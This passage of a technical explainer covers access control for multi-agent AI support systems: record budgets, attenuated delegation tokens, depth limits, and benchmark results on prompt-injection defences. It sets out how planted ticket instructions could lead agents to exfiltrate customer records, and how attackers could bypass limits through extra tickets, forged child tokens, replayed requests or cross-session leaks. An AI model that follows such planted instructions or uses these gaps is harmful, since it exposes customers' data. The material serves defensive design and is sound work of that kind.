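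The same noise makes differential privacy unsuitable for looking up one customer's order. The answer to the bakery's complaint about a double charge depends entirely on the bakery's own invoices. Differential privacy requires the answer to be almost equally likely if those invoices were different, so an accurate answer would violate it. The noise is also a problem for small groups, because an average error of 10 is too large for a branch with 25 customers.

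A tighter budget makes answers less accurate. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured errors in risk classifications based on combined data. As the average total budget fell from 31.25 to 0.62, the error rose from 0.6% to 15.7% with one method, but only from 0.4% to 3.6% with a better one.

A system can also answer more questions on the same budget by recognising when they overlap. When Wu ran DProvDB, a differentially private database system that does this, it answered up to 571 counting questions, while a simpler method answered 35 on the same budget. FactGate, by comparison, deducts nothing from its budget for an exact repeat. However, FactGate's budget counts exact facts, while DProvDB's limits what the answers reveal about any one person.

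*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) applies the idea to the text that an agent writes from company data. It relates privacy loss to message length and to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. For the support agent, it seems safer to add noise to statistics in the database and have the agent report them accurately. The software company could do this for its industry-wide payment figures, where each group is large and nobody needs an exact number.

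### When should the total reset?

If the total never resets, the limit eventually blocks honest work. An employee whose tickets each need 20 new records would reach a limit of 200 after ten tickets. Resetting it too often gives little protection. With a daily limit of 200, an intruder could copy all 625 of the bakery's records in four days, which is less time than the agent that broke into WorkOS had.

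FactGate starts a new ledger for each newly approved task, so two tasks for the same person can release twice as much data as one. A record counts again in the second task even if it hasn't changed. When a new copy of the data appears, a running task keeps its old copy and ledger. Wu relies on the people who approve tasks to notice when someone splits one purpose across several tasks.

Customers can open support tickets without approval. Even with a limit of 200 records per ticket, an attacker who takes over a bakery employee's login could copy every record by opening four tickets. The software company can also limit each login, for example to 300 distinct records over any seven days. The attacker would then need more than two weeks. The seven days should be a moving window, because a reset every Monday would allow 300 records on Sunday night and another 300 a few hours later. A reopened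 ticket should keep its old record total.

Some legitimate tickets will need more than 200 records. A staff member can then raise the limit for that ticket, after seeing how many records the agent has read and what it plans to search for next. The agent may request the increase but must not be able to approve it, because a planted instruction could get it to do so.

Resetting a ledger doesn't erase the answers an attacker has already saved, and the attacker can combine them with new ones. Under differential privacy, the losses also keep adding up after a reset. If the company grants a new budget of ε = 1 every day for the same data, the total after 30 days is ε = 30. The definition then allows one person's data to make an answer about ten trillion times more likely, which is practically no protection.

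## How is access narrowed when one agent hands work to another?

Suppose the support agent asks a summary agent to summarise ticket 7041, the bakery's complaint about the double charge. The easiest way to let the summary agent read the ticket is to give it a copy of the support agent's access token. The job requires one record, but the token gives access to all 625 of the bakery's records and every tool the support agent has. If the ticket contains a planted instruction, the summary agent may follow it with access to all those records and tools.

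For a job this small, the support agent can put the ticket's text in its request and pass on no access. The billing agent needs some access because it has to look up invoices to work out a refund, and the company has to make sure it gets less than the support agent has.

### Attenuation as a rule on sets

Attenuation means that an agent can't pass on wider access than it has. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, expresses this with sets. Let C(T) be the set of all combinations of tool and arguments that token T permits. If the parent is the delegating agent's token and the child is the token it hands over, then

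C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

One way to guarantee this is to take the access someone requests for the new agent and keep only the part that the parent also permits. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, builds tokens this way. If P is the support agent's access and R is the request, the billing agent receives P ∩ R:

| | Support agent's access (P) | Request for the billing agent (R) | New token (P ∩ R) |
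|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Ticket search, invoice search | Invoice search, refund payment | Invoice search |
| Tenants | 118 | 118 and 119 | 118 |
| Rows per answer | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Expires at | 10:30 | 11:00 | 10:30 |

The request for tenant 119 doesn't expand the token's access, whether it comes from a planted instruction or a mistake by the model.

If R covers everything in P, the billing agent gets a full copy of the support agent's access. Niyikiza allows such copies because they can help move work to a new process, but suggests that companies may want to log them as unusual. Having ordinary code choose R is safer than letting the model choose it. For example, a fixed template could limit the billing agent to searching invoices for the ticket's tenant, with at most 20 rows per answer and access ending after 15 minutes.

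The billing agent also can't keep its own service account, because in Niyikiza's design an agent acts only under the token it receives.

### Asking a server for a narrower token

Many web services use OAuth, a family of standards for granting programs limited access. It includes a way to trade one token for another, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define. The standard dates from 2020 and also goes by its number, RFC 8693. A hand-over could work like this:

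1. The support agent's software sends its token to the authorization server, the server that issues access tokens. It states which service the new token is for and what the token should allow. It can attach another token that identifies the billing agent.
2. The server checks the tokens and the company's policy.
3. The server issues a new token or refuses.
4. The billing agent uses the new token to search invoices.

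In the standard's example, a website's front end receives a user's token and exchanges it for one that works only at a single back-end service and expires after one minute.

The standard permits the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it, so the narrowing depends on the company's policy. If the server doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for more tokens. A request that lists several permissions and several services covers every combination of them. For example, if an agent needs to read invoices and write notes on tickets, and it requests "read" and "write" for both systems in one token, it is also requesting permission to change invoices. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

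The new token can record who has been involved. For a refund, the relevant part might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "bakery-employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The agents work on the employee's behalf. The billing agent is acting now, and the support agent acted before it. This record helps an investigator but doesn't enforce attenuation. Asor points out that, under the standard, a service considers only the current actor and the token's main contents when it decides whether to allow a request, and earlier actors are included only for information.

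The record also leaves out the limits that applied at each hand-over, so a service sees the final permissions but can't tell whether an agent along the way narrowed or widened them (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, proposes adding a list with one entry per hand-over, each signed by the authorization server. Each entry contains the permissions passed on, which must be no broader than those before. The delegating agent can sign the entry too, so that neither it nor the server can invent or deny a hand-over alone. The server can also pause and ask the user to approve, for instance when one agent delegates to another for the first time. The proposal covers a single line of agents and defers cases where several lines meet at one agent.

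*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related gap, the lack of common rules in Token Exchange for preserving and checking the list of actors over several exchanges. It defines six ways to do this.

Every hand-over needs a request to the server, so agents can't delegate while the server is down. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) weighs this dependence and the added delay against the benefits of keeping policy in one place and making access simpler to withdraw. For the support agent, the delay would probably be small compared with the time the model takes to write a request.

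*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommended practices built on existing standards, also uses Token Exchange. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a tool exchange the token it received from an agent for a new one, rather than forward the original to the services behind the tool. For a tool made up of several small programs, they recommend transaction tokens, which are short-lived and tied to the details of one request. A thief who finds an ordinary access token in a log file could use it to make a different request, such as a larger payment, but could not do this with a transaction token.

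They also rule out giving the language model any credentials. The software around the model should hold and exchange the tokens, so a planted instruction can't get the model to reveal them.

### Narrowing a token without a server

Some tokens let the holder make a narrower version without contacting anyone. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with a chain of codes. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions and a tag, which the issuer first computes from a secret key. To add a restriction, such as "tenant 118 only", the holder computes

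new tag = HMAC(old tag, restriction)

and passes on the new tag without the old one. HMAC is a standard function that nobody can feasibly run backwards, so the recipient can't recover the old tag and remove the restriction. The service that receives the macaroon starts from the secret key, repeats the calculation and compares the result.

Every service that checks macaroons therefore needs the secret key or has to ask a service that has it. Anyone with the key can also create macaroons that grant any access. This may be acceptable inside one company, but it is a poor fit for agents that work across several companies.

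Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with a public key that can't be used to make new tokens. Biscuit's restrictions are short programs in a logic language, so each service needs software to run them. Asor and Niyikiza also use public-key signatures, but they keep OAuth's usual token format and replace the logic programs with simple restrictions, such as a maximum or a list of allowed values.

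### Asor's chain of tokens

In Asor's design, each agent in a chain has its own signed token. Apart from identifiers, keys and times, the billing agent's token could look like this:

```json
{
  "del_depth": 1,
  "par_hash": "(hash of the support agent's token)",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agent_delegation",
    "scopes": ["invoices.read"],
    "constraints": [
      { "key": "tenant", "one_of": [118] },
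      { "key": "ticket", "one_of": [7041] },
      { "key": "max_rows", "max": 20 }
    ]
  }]
}
```

The `scopes` line lists the permitted operations. For example, `invoices.*` covers every operation on invoices, but not operations under a similar name, such as `invoices-archive.read`. The constraints limit how the agent may use the permitted operations. In Asor, they can set a minimum or maximum value, list allowed or forbidden values, require text to start with a given prefix, or set the highest permitted level on a scale.

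Suppose the billing agent asks another agent to check whether invoices 5012 and 5013 are duplicates. The three tokens might contain these limits:

| | Support agent | Billing agent | Duplicate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Operations | Read tickets and invoices | Read invoices | Read invoices |
| Tenant | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| Invoices | Any | Any | 5012 and 5013 |
| `max_rows` | 50 | 20 | 2 |
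| Expires at | 10:30 | 10:15 | 10:05 |

The duplicate checker sends all three tokens with its request. The enforcement point then makes eight checks and refuses the request as soon as one fails.

1. **Signatures.** Every token must have a valid signature, and a key that the enforcement point already trusts must have signed the support agent's token. If the billing agent edits its token to say tenant 119, the signature no longer matches.
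2. **Link to the parent.** The enforcement point computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each parent token and compares it with the one stored in the child. An agent therefore can't detach its token from one ticket's chain and attach it to another's.
3. **Depth.** The tokens must be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, without exceeding the maximum in the support agent's token. A maximum of 3 allows these three tokens but no fourth.
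4. **Narrowing.** Each token must stay within its parent's limits. If the billing agent gives the duplicate checker a `max_rows` of 30, the request fails because 30 is more than 20. It also fails if `max_rows` is missing, because Asor treats a missing limit as no limit.
5. **Expiry.** No token may have expired or be set to outlive its parent.
6. **Proof of key.** Each token is tied to its holder's private key, a secret number that the holder uses to sign requests. The duplicate checker signs this request with its key, so someone who has copied only the token can't use it.
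7. **Revocation.** The enforcement point looks up each token in a stored list of withdrawn tokens, if the token refers to one. Withdrawing the support agent's token therefore blocks the whole chain.
8. **The action itself.** The request must fit the last token. The duplicate checker may read invoice 5012 but not invoice 5020, and may receive 2 rows but not 3.

The enforcement point can make these checks without calling the server that issued the support agent's token, though it has to download the list of withdrawn tokens from time to time. It must also reject any token containing a kind of constraint it doesn't recognise, since ignoring the constraint would widen the agent's access.

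The row limit applies to each answer, so the billing agent could still copy all the bakery's records over many requests. The support agent could also give ten agents a limit of 20 rows each, because Asor leaves it to the issuing system to limit how many agents receive tokens. A running total for the ticket covers both cases if every agent's queries count toward it. The example therefore includes the ticket number as a constraint. Later agents can't drop or change it, so the tool can always add their queries to the right ticket's total.

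For `max_rows` to work, the enforcement point also has to determine how many rows a request will return. The simplest solution is to require a row limit in every search and compare it with the token's `max_rows` before the query runs.

### A missing rule about signatures

Asor's first check requires a trusted key for the first token but doesn't specify whose key must sign the later ones. If an enforcement point accepted any valid signature, the duplicate checker could give itself all of the support agent's access. It has a copy of the support agent's token because it must send the whole chain, so it could write a new child of that token with the same access, sign it and tie it to its own key. The new token would pass the other checks.

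Niyikiza's design closes this gap by requiring the key tied to the parent token to sign each child token, so only the support agent can create children of its token. Any company that builds on Asor's text should add the same rule.

The two designs otherwise have much in common, including the hash of the parent and the proof of key. In Niyikiza's example, a token lets an agent read two quarterly reports and search an index for one hour. The agent then makes a token that lets another agent read only one of the reports for half an hour, but not search the index.

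Niyikiza is stricter about the arguments of a tool call. If a token restricts any of a tool's arguments, each call must contain exactly the arguments the token lists. Suppose the support agent's token restricts only the tenant in an invoice search. The billing agent then can't narrow the search to invoices 5012 and 5013, because a call with an invoice number would break the rule. The support agent's token would have to list the invoice number from the start, with any value allowed, and every search would then have to include one. The rule stops an agent from adding an argument that nobody considered, but companies have to plan for later hand-overs when they issue the first token.

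Chains can also become too long for some networks. Niyikiza estimates that one token usually takes 1 to 4 kilobytes, while many web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes in a request's header. Agents should therefore send the chain in the request's body.

Little evidence exists so far about how well either design works in practice. Both have working code, and Asor provides test cases of chains that software must accept or reject. Niyikiza describes the narrowing check as the new and least proven part. An automated search found no mistakes in its rules with up to 8 constraints and 8 values, but the verification is unfinished.

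### The wider token stays valid

In Niyikiza's design, the last agent receives every parent token along with its own, and all of them remain valid. Neil Madden asked on the OAuth working group's mailing list what would stop that agent from using one of the wider tokens. Macaroons don't have this problem. When a holder adds a restriction and passes the macaroon on, the recipient doesn't get the old tag and so can't use the wider version.

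Niyikiza, writing as Niki (2026), replied that the parent token stays valid on purpose, because the support agent may need to make further searches or delegate to other agents after giving the billing agent a token. A copy of the parent token is useless without the matching private key, which never leaves the support agent. Niyikiza acknowledged that someone who steals the key has the token's full access until the token expires or is withdrawn, and that the design lacks the protection macaroons get from discarding the old tag.

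This is a good answer as long as each agent has its own key. If a company runs the support agent and the billing agent in one program with a shared key, the billing agent can use either token. Asor answers the objection similarly, adding the link to the parent and the list of withdrawn tokens. The link does little against this threat, because the agent would use the parent token itself and wouldn't need to attach anything to it.

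Token Exchange also leaves the old token valid, but the billing agent receives only the new one. This is an advantage of the online method, because a mistake with keys can't expose a token the agent never had.

Neither method protects the support agent from what other agents send back. If a planted instruction in a ticket gets into the summary, the support agent will read it and may follow it using its own wider access. Isolation between customers still limits the damage to the bakery's records.

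A thief might also copy a signed request and send it again. Niyikiza suggests accepting a proof of key up to 30 seconds before or after the time it states, which gives the thief about a minute to do this. The design requires enforcement points to block repeats of payments and other actions with lasting effects, but treats repeated reads as harmless. That seems wrong for customer records, because a repeated read could deliver them to the thief. The enforcement point should remember each proof's number and accept it only once.

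### Withdrawing access from a whole chain

When agents create tokens without a server, no central system has a record of them. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. If the bakery's employee withdraws the support agent's access, there is no clear way to notify every service immediately.

Asor's list of withdrawn tokens takes effect only when the enforcement point downloads a new copy. If it does so every ten minutes, a withdrawn token can keep working for up to ten minutes, longer than many of these tokens last. Asor therefore relies mainly on short lifetimes, from seconds to minutes for the agents that carry out the work. Niyikiza leaves revocation to a possible later document and recommends that the final token in a chain last about as long as one tool call. The design's suggested maximum for any token is 90 days, far too long for a support ticket.

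Even a short-lived credential can give fast software enough time to copy the bakery's records. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well, so that the possible damage is known even if revocation comes late. But a signed token can't count its own uses, so the enforcement points have to keep a shared count, which brings back some of the central record-keeping that offline tokens avoid.

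In the September revision, Asor suggests that companies needing immediate revocation issue and use their tokens through an online server. The server can reject a revoked token at once, but agents again depend on the server being available.

Token Exchange seems the better choice for the software company while all its agents run on its own systems. The company already needs a login server to issue tokens with the tenant number, and that server can also apply the hand-over templates. Offline tokens become more useful when a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, which Niki describes as the intended case. For example, the support agent might delegate to a payment provider's agent that can't use the software company's server.

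### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. An individual draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless the author updates it. Asor's and Niyikiza's drafts both have "Standards Track" in their headings, which is only their intended status.

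| Document | Status | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | Approved as a Proposed Standard | 2020 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by an IETF working group | Replaced by the group's own draft |
| Asor | Individual draft | September 2026, expires 7 March 2027 |
| Niyikiza | Individual draft | June 2026, expires 17 December 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | Individual draft | June 2026, expires 8 December 2026 |
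| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft | June 2026, expires 17 December 2026 |

The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group adopted the recommendations by Kasselman and colleagues. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's records listed the group's version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, as the replacement. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard, if it ever does. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from Anthropic, already adapts it for platforms that run many agents for each customer.

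The individual drafts are still changing too. Asor published the first version on 27 August 2026 and revised it within weeks. The revision added exact rules for names such as `invoices.*` and a constraint for minimum values, which another draft's author had found missing. It also dropped a field that listed where an agent could use its token.

Asor wants the design to converge with Niyikiza's, but the two designs don't yet work together. Both use a field called `del_max_depth` for the maximum length of a chain. A value of 3 allows three tokens, and so two hand-overs, in Asor's version, but four tokens and three hand-overs in Niyikiza's. A company that mixed software for the two designs could permit one more hand-over than it intended.

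## What does a limit on delegation depth achieve?

A depth limit sets how many times in a row agents may pass work on. With a limit of 2, the support agent can delegate to the billing agent and the billing agent to the duplicate checker, but the duplicate checker has to finish the job itself. This stops the chain from growing without end. It does much less to limit how many records the agents read, because one agent can still delegate to many others.

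### The 1999 debate

In the 1990s an IETF group designed SPKI, a system of digital certificates that give the holder of a private key permission to do something. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, also known as RFC 2693, describe three camps in the group:

- **No control.** Someone who may use a permission but not delegate it can lend out their private key, or act as a go-between who signs requests for someone else. A ban therefore doesn't work, and it may encourage people to share keys.
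- **Yes or no.** An owner sometimes needs to rule out further delegation. The US Commerce Department might let manufacturers declare encryption software exportable, but it would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer.
- **A number.** An owner may want to limit how far a permission spreads.

The group's original design set a numeric limit on delegation depth, but the group settled on a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission can be delegated. Nobody could predict the right depth, since a user might always need one more level, for example to give a laptop a temporary key. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many people receive the permission at each level, so it controls the spread only loosely.

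The group saw the logic of the go-between argument but assumed that most people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. Such hardware can't stop a go-between, though Ellison and colleagues thought the lack of a network connection might.

### Do these arguments hold for AI agents?

AI agents are nearly always online, and many exchange messages as part of their work, so they can easily act as go-betweens. If the duplicate checker is allowed to read invoices 5012 and 5013 but not to delegate, it can still copy both invoices into a message to another agent.

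However, the other agent gains no access of its own. The enforcement point applies the duplicate checker's limits to every search, and the records count toward the ticket's total. The main problem is that the company can't tell which agent asked for the data, because the log lists only the duplicate checker. A ban on delegation could make the log less informative, much as the "no control" camp feared that a ban would lead to shared keys.

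How well a company can predict the right depth depends on the work. On an open-ended research task, the model decides how to divide the job as it goes. A support desk is more predictable, and the longest chain in the double-charge example has two hand-overs. But a support desk can still have an equivalent of the laptop problem. If an agent moves its work to a new process with a new key, the move uses up one level of a limit that counts tokens, even though no other agent has joined.

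A company that shares customer data can be in much the same situation as the Commerce Department. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes access tokens with a field for the number of further hand-overs allowed. In one example, a company's customer-management system gives an outside analytics firm read access to some of its data and sets the field to 0, so the firm can't pass the access on. A company that needs a contract with everyone who handles its customers' data has good reason to set this limit, but a yes-or-no field would work equally well for that purpose.

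### Depth and fan-out

The objection about width applies fully to AI agents, since software can start new agents in seconds. If every agent delegates to b others and the last agents are at depth d, the number of agents is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

The table shows how many agents this allows, and how many records they could read if each had its own limit of 200.

| Fan-out | Depth | Agents | Sum of separate limits | One shared limit |
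|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 800 | 200 |
| 4 | 3 | 85 | 17,000 | 200 |
| 20 | 2 | 421 | 84,200 | 200 |

Reducing the depth from 3 to 2 doesn't help if the fan-out rises from 4 to 20, because the number of agents grows almost fivefold, to 421. Without isolation, those agents could read a third of the company's database while working on one ticket. Isolation would limit them to the bakery's 625 records, but four agents with separate record caps could read all of those, and even a depth limit of 1 allows four agents.

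If all the agents on a ticket share one ledger, as in FactGate, the limit stays at 200 however many take part. But one careless agent can then use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for the others.

### Why copied tokens can't share a total

An enforcement point that checks tokens offline can check what each token permits, but it has no record of what other agents have just read. Suppose a ticket has 10 records left, and the billing agent and the summary agent each hold a token for 10. If they use separate enforcement points that can't communicate, each agent can read 10 records, for a total of 20. Neither token permits more than its parent, so attenuation doesn't prevent this.

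*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that two sites that can't communicate can't both remain free to spend the same unit of a budget without risking that they spend it twice. The budget has to be divided beforehand, or at least one site has to refuse to spend that unit.

Dividing the record budget equally among agents is safe but wasteful. If the company splits 200 records among 20 agents, an agent that needs 15 has to stop at 10 even if the others have read nothing. Zhu and Wang instead let agents reserve part of the budget, pass some of it on and return what they don't use.

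Returning a worker's unused permission to the coordinator is risky because replies can get lost. In one example, a task may make two payments, and workers A and B each have permission for one. B pays, and A sends its payment, but A's confirmation gets lost. The coordinator treats A's payment as failed and gives A's permission to B. B pays again, then A's delayed payment goes through, so the task makes three payments when only two were allowed.

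Zhu and Wang prevent this by setting aside the most a request could use before the agent sends it. That amount stays set aside until the receiving service proves what happened. If it never does, the system writes the amount off. At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total issued.

Their design allows for budgets on data disclosure as well as money. Applied to the bakery's ticket, it could work like this:

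| Event | Support agent's share | Billing agent's share | Uncertain | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket opens | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The support agent reads 20 records | 180 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| It gives the billing agent a share of 40 | 140 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| The billing agent sends a search for up to 10 records, and the reply gets lost | 140 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| The database's log shows that the search returned 6 | 140 | 34 | 0 | 26 |
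| The billing agent finishes and returns its share | 174 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Zhu and Wang tested the method with small models of the system and with two programs that they crashed at chosen moments. The budget held in every case they tried, and the tests caught a deliberately faulty version that returned budget after a timeout. They did not test it with live language models or in production, but the problem does occur in practice. They cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

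The software company can keep using the ticket's ledger because all its records are in one database. Unlike separate shares, the ledger counts a record only once when two agents read it. Reserved shares make more sense when an agent at another company has to work from its own copy of the data.

### Where designs put the limit

Asor suggests a low maximum for every chain, such as 5. This design counts tokens, so a maximum of 5 allows four hand-overs. With a fan-out of 5, that would still permit 781 agents.

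*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) also suggests a maximum depth of 5, because long chains make access harder to withdraw and audit. In Sweeney's design, a server approves every hand-over. When a user withdraws access, the server has to cut off all the agents further down the chain within five seconds. That work depends on the total number of agents, so limiting their number would address it more directly than limiting depth. Neither proposal explains why the maximum should be 5 instead of, say, 3.

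*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) sets a separate maximum delegation depth for each pair of agent types. In its example, a supervisor can delegate to a worker with a maximum depth of 3. Every hand-over needs a rule for that pair of types and must reduce the number of hand-overs remaining.

For the software company, the list of allowed pairs may matter more than the maximum depth. If the support agent may delegate to the billing agent and the summary agent, the billing agent may delegate to the duplicate checker, and no other pairs are allowed, then no chain can have more than two hand-overs, even without a maximum. The company needs a maximum only if an agent can delegate to its own type or if the rules form a loop. It is probably also easier for the company to decide which agents should work together than to guess a suitable depth.

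AGENTCAP's budget rule says that a new agent's allowance of tool calls can't exceed its parent's, but it doesn't limit the combined allowance of several new agents. Under that rule alone, an agent with 10 calls could give 10 to each of four others.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) stores delegations as links in a graph. An agent can read a file only if a chain of links leads back to a user who may read it and the agent has an active session in the right project or department. A policy can set a maximum number of further hand-overs, K, where 0 forbids them and 1 allows one. To enforce this, the policy would define a separate relation for each level, each following one more link than the last. Ibrahim and Li leave this out of their core model.

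An advantage of the graph is that the system checks it at every request, so if the company lowers the maximum, the change can affect existing delegations immediately. A token checked offline normally keeps its old maximum until it expires or someone withdraws it.

| Design | What the limit counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Asor | Tokens in the chain | 5 suggested |
| Sweeney | Depth of the chain | 5 suggested |
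| Li and colleagues | Hand-overs still allowed | 0 in the analytics example |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Depth allowed for a pair of agent types | 3 in an example |
| Ibrahim and Li | Hand-overs after the first agent | None suggested |

### Limits in current products

Some agent products already limit depth, mostly to stop agents from starting too many others. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives a default maximum depth of 1, so the main agent can start other agents but those agents can't start more. By default, at most six agent threads can be open at once. That cap doesn't limit the total number of agents over a long session, since a new one can start when another finishes.

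According to *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, an independent blog post (Vaughan, 2026), the depth setting stops an agent's children from starting further agents indefinitely, which nothing prevented before.

Codex can also give all child agents one shared budget, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*. The budget counts tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and Codex stops the work when the budget runs out. Vaughan's example allows 100,000 tokens. Such a budget helps limit cost but is a poor limit on customer data. At about four characters per token, the bakery's 625 records total about 62,500 tokens, so the agents could read every record once within the budget.

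OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a configurable maximum delegation depth and allows each agent five active children by default. Agents at the maximum depth don't receive the tools for starting others, so the limit doesn't depend on their following an instruction. But each agent that manages others has its own allowance of five, so a maximum depth of 2 would allow 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 active agents by default, unless another setting stopped them first.

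Vendors can also change a product's delegation limits without much notice. An unofficial guide, claudefa.st's *nested subagents*, reports that version 2.1.172 of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let child agents start agents of their own while the official documentation still ruled this out. A company that relies on such a limit should test it after each update.

A low limit on delegation depth doesn't narrow what each agent can read. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in child agents inherit the permission rules of the parent conversation, though most have fewer tools.

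### A proof about harm along a chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines a depth limit with several other checks. Each session starts with a signed record of what the agents may do and a budget with six ceilings:

- the delegation depth
- the total potential harm, called the blast radius
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across different domains
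- the computing cost

Software outside the model enforces the ceilings. They can fall from one agent to the next but never rise.

For the blast radius, the company gives each resource a score from 0 to 1. The score depends on how many people or systems a misuse would affect, how hard the damage would be to undo and how sensitive the data is. A customer record scores 0.72 in Muruaga's example. An agent can use a resource only if it has permission and the score fits within its remaining budget. For the agent pᵢ at depth i,

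Reach(pᵢ) = Permitted(pᵢ) ∩ {r : score(r) ≤ ceiling(pᵢ) − used(pᵢ)}.

Muruaga proves that reachable harm can't grow along a chain, or

Reach(pᵢ) ⊆ Reach(pᵢ₋₁).

The proof compares each agent with the one that delegated to it:

1. The new agent's permissions are no wider.
2. Its ceiling is no higher.
3. It starts with the delegating agent's used budget already charged to it, so it has no more budget left.

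The same argument applies at every later hand-over.

Muruaga's default lowers the ceiling by 30% at each hand-over. Suppose the support agent has a ceiling of 10 and reads five customer records, which uses 5 × 0.72 = 3.6 of it. The table shows how many more records each agent could read if the agents before it read no more.

| Depth | Ceiling | Already used | Left | Further records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
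| 0 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 3.6 | None | 0 |

The shrinking ceiling causes this decline. Muruaga acknowledges that without it, an agent at depth 8 could have the same reach as the first agent and still satisfy the theorem.

The proof assumes that permissions narrow at every step, that a resource has the same score for every agent and that used budget carries over. It also compares agents only along one chain. If the support agent delegated to two billing agents, each could read four records, and a shared counter would be needed to prevent them from reading eight between them.

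### What the tests of this system measured

Muruaga ran 99 tests on chains with two to eight hand-overs. The system correctly allowed the request in 23 tests and correctly refused it in the other 76. The tests covered attempts to widen access, exceed a budget, misuse an approval and combine forbidden actions across several agents. They show that the software follows its own rules on long chains, but they don't compare different depth limits or measure how much harm a depth limit prevents.

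In a separate set of attacks that Muruaga designed, one agent tried to act beyond the maximum depth, and the system blocked the attempt. Another attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it out in the next, because the system doesn't track actions across sessions.

The larger attack tests used three public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have resisted the attack. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench supplied further attacks, which Muruaga checked against the rules without running a live agent.

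| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: making unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: causing direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench: disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench: stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |

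Muruaga doesn't attribute any of these reductions to the depth limit. The system stopped data theft mainly by forbidding certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, the success rate for data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. Deletions and unwanted changes became rarer because the system compared each action with the stated purpose of the task. Direct harm remained common because a single permitted action can cause harm without breaking a rule about combinations.

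A comparison with Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls, supports this reading. Progent doesn't carry a used budget from one agent to the next, but it also stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tasks where Muruaga could compare the two systems.

AGENTCAP's results are similar. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to 0%, with checks such as confirming that a payment's recipient came from a trusted source. In other tests, it blocked all nine attempts to widen delegated access or reuse it in an unrelated session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't report a separate result for the depth limit.

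Muruaga's checks also made agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of an AgentDojo task and a planted attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when there was a simulated person to approve those actions.

| Tasks | Completed without the system | Approvals refused | Approvals simulated |
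|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Chat | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

These losses come from the whole set of checks, so they don't show the effect of a depth limit alone. A depth limit should cause no losses on tasks that need no delegation.

### What depth does limit

A depth limit works best against runaway delegation. If the billing agent asks the support agent for a missing detail and the support agent delegates the question back, the two could pass it back and forth indefinitely. A depth limit ends the loop after a fixed number of handovers. It doesn't stop an agent that keeps starting new helpers at the same level, so the company also needs a limit on the total number of agents per ticket.

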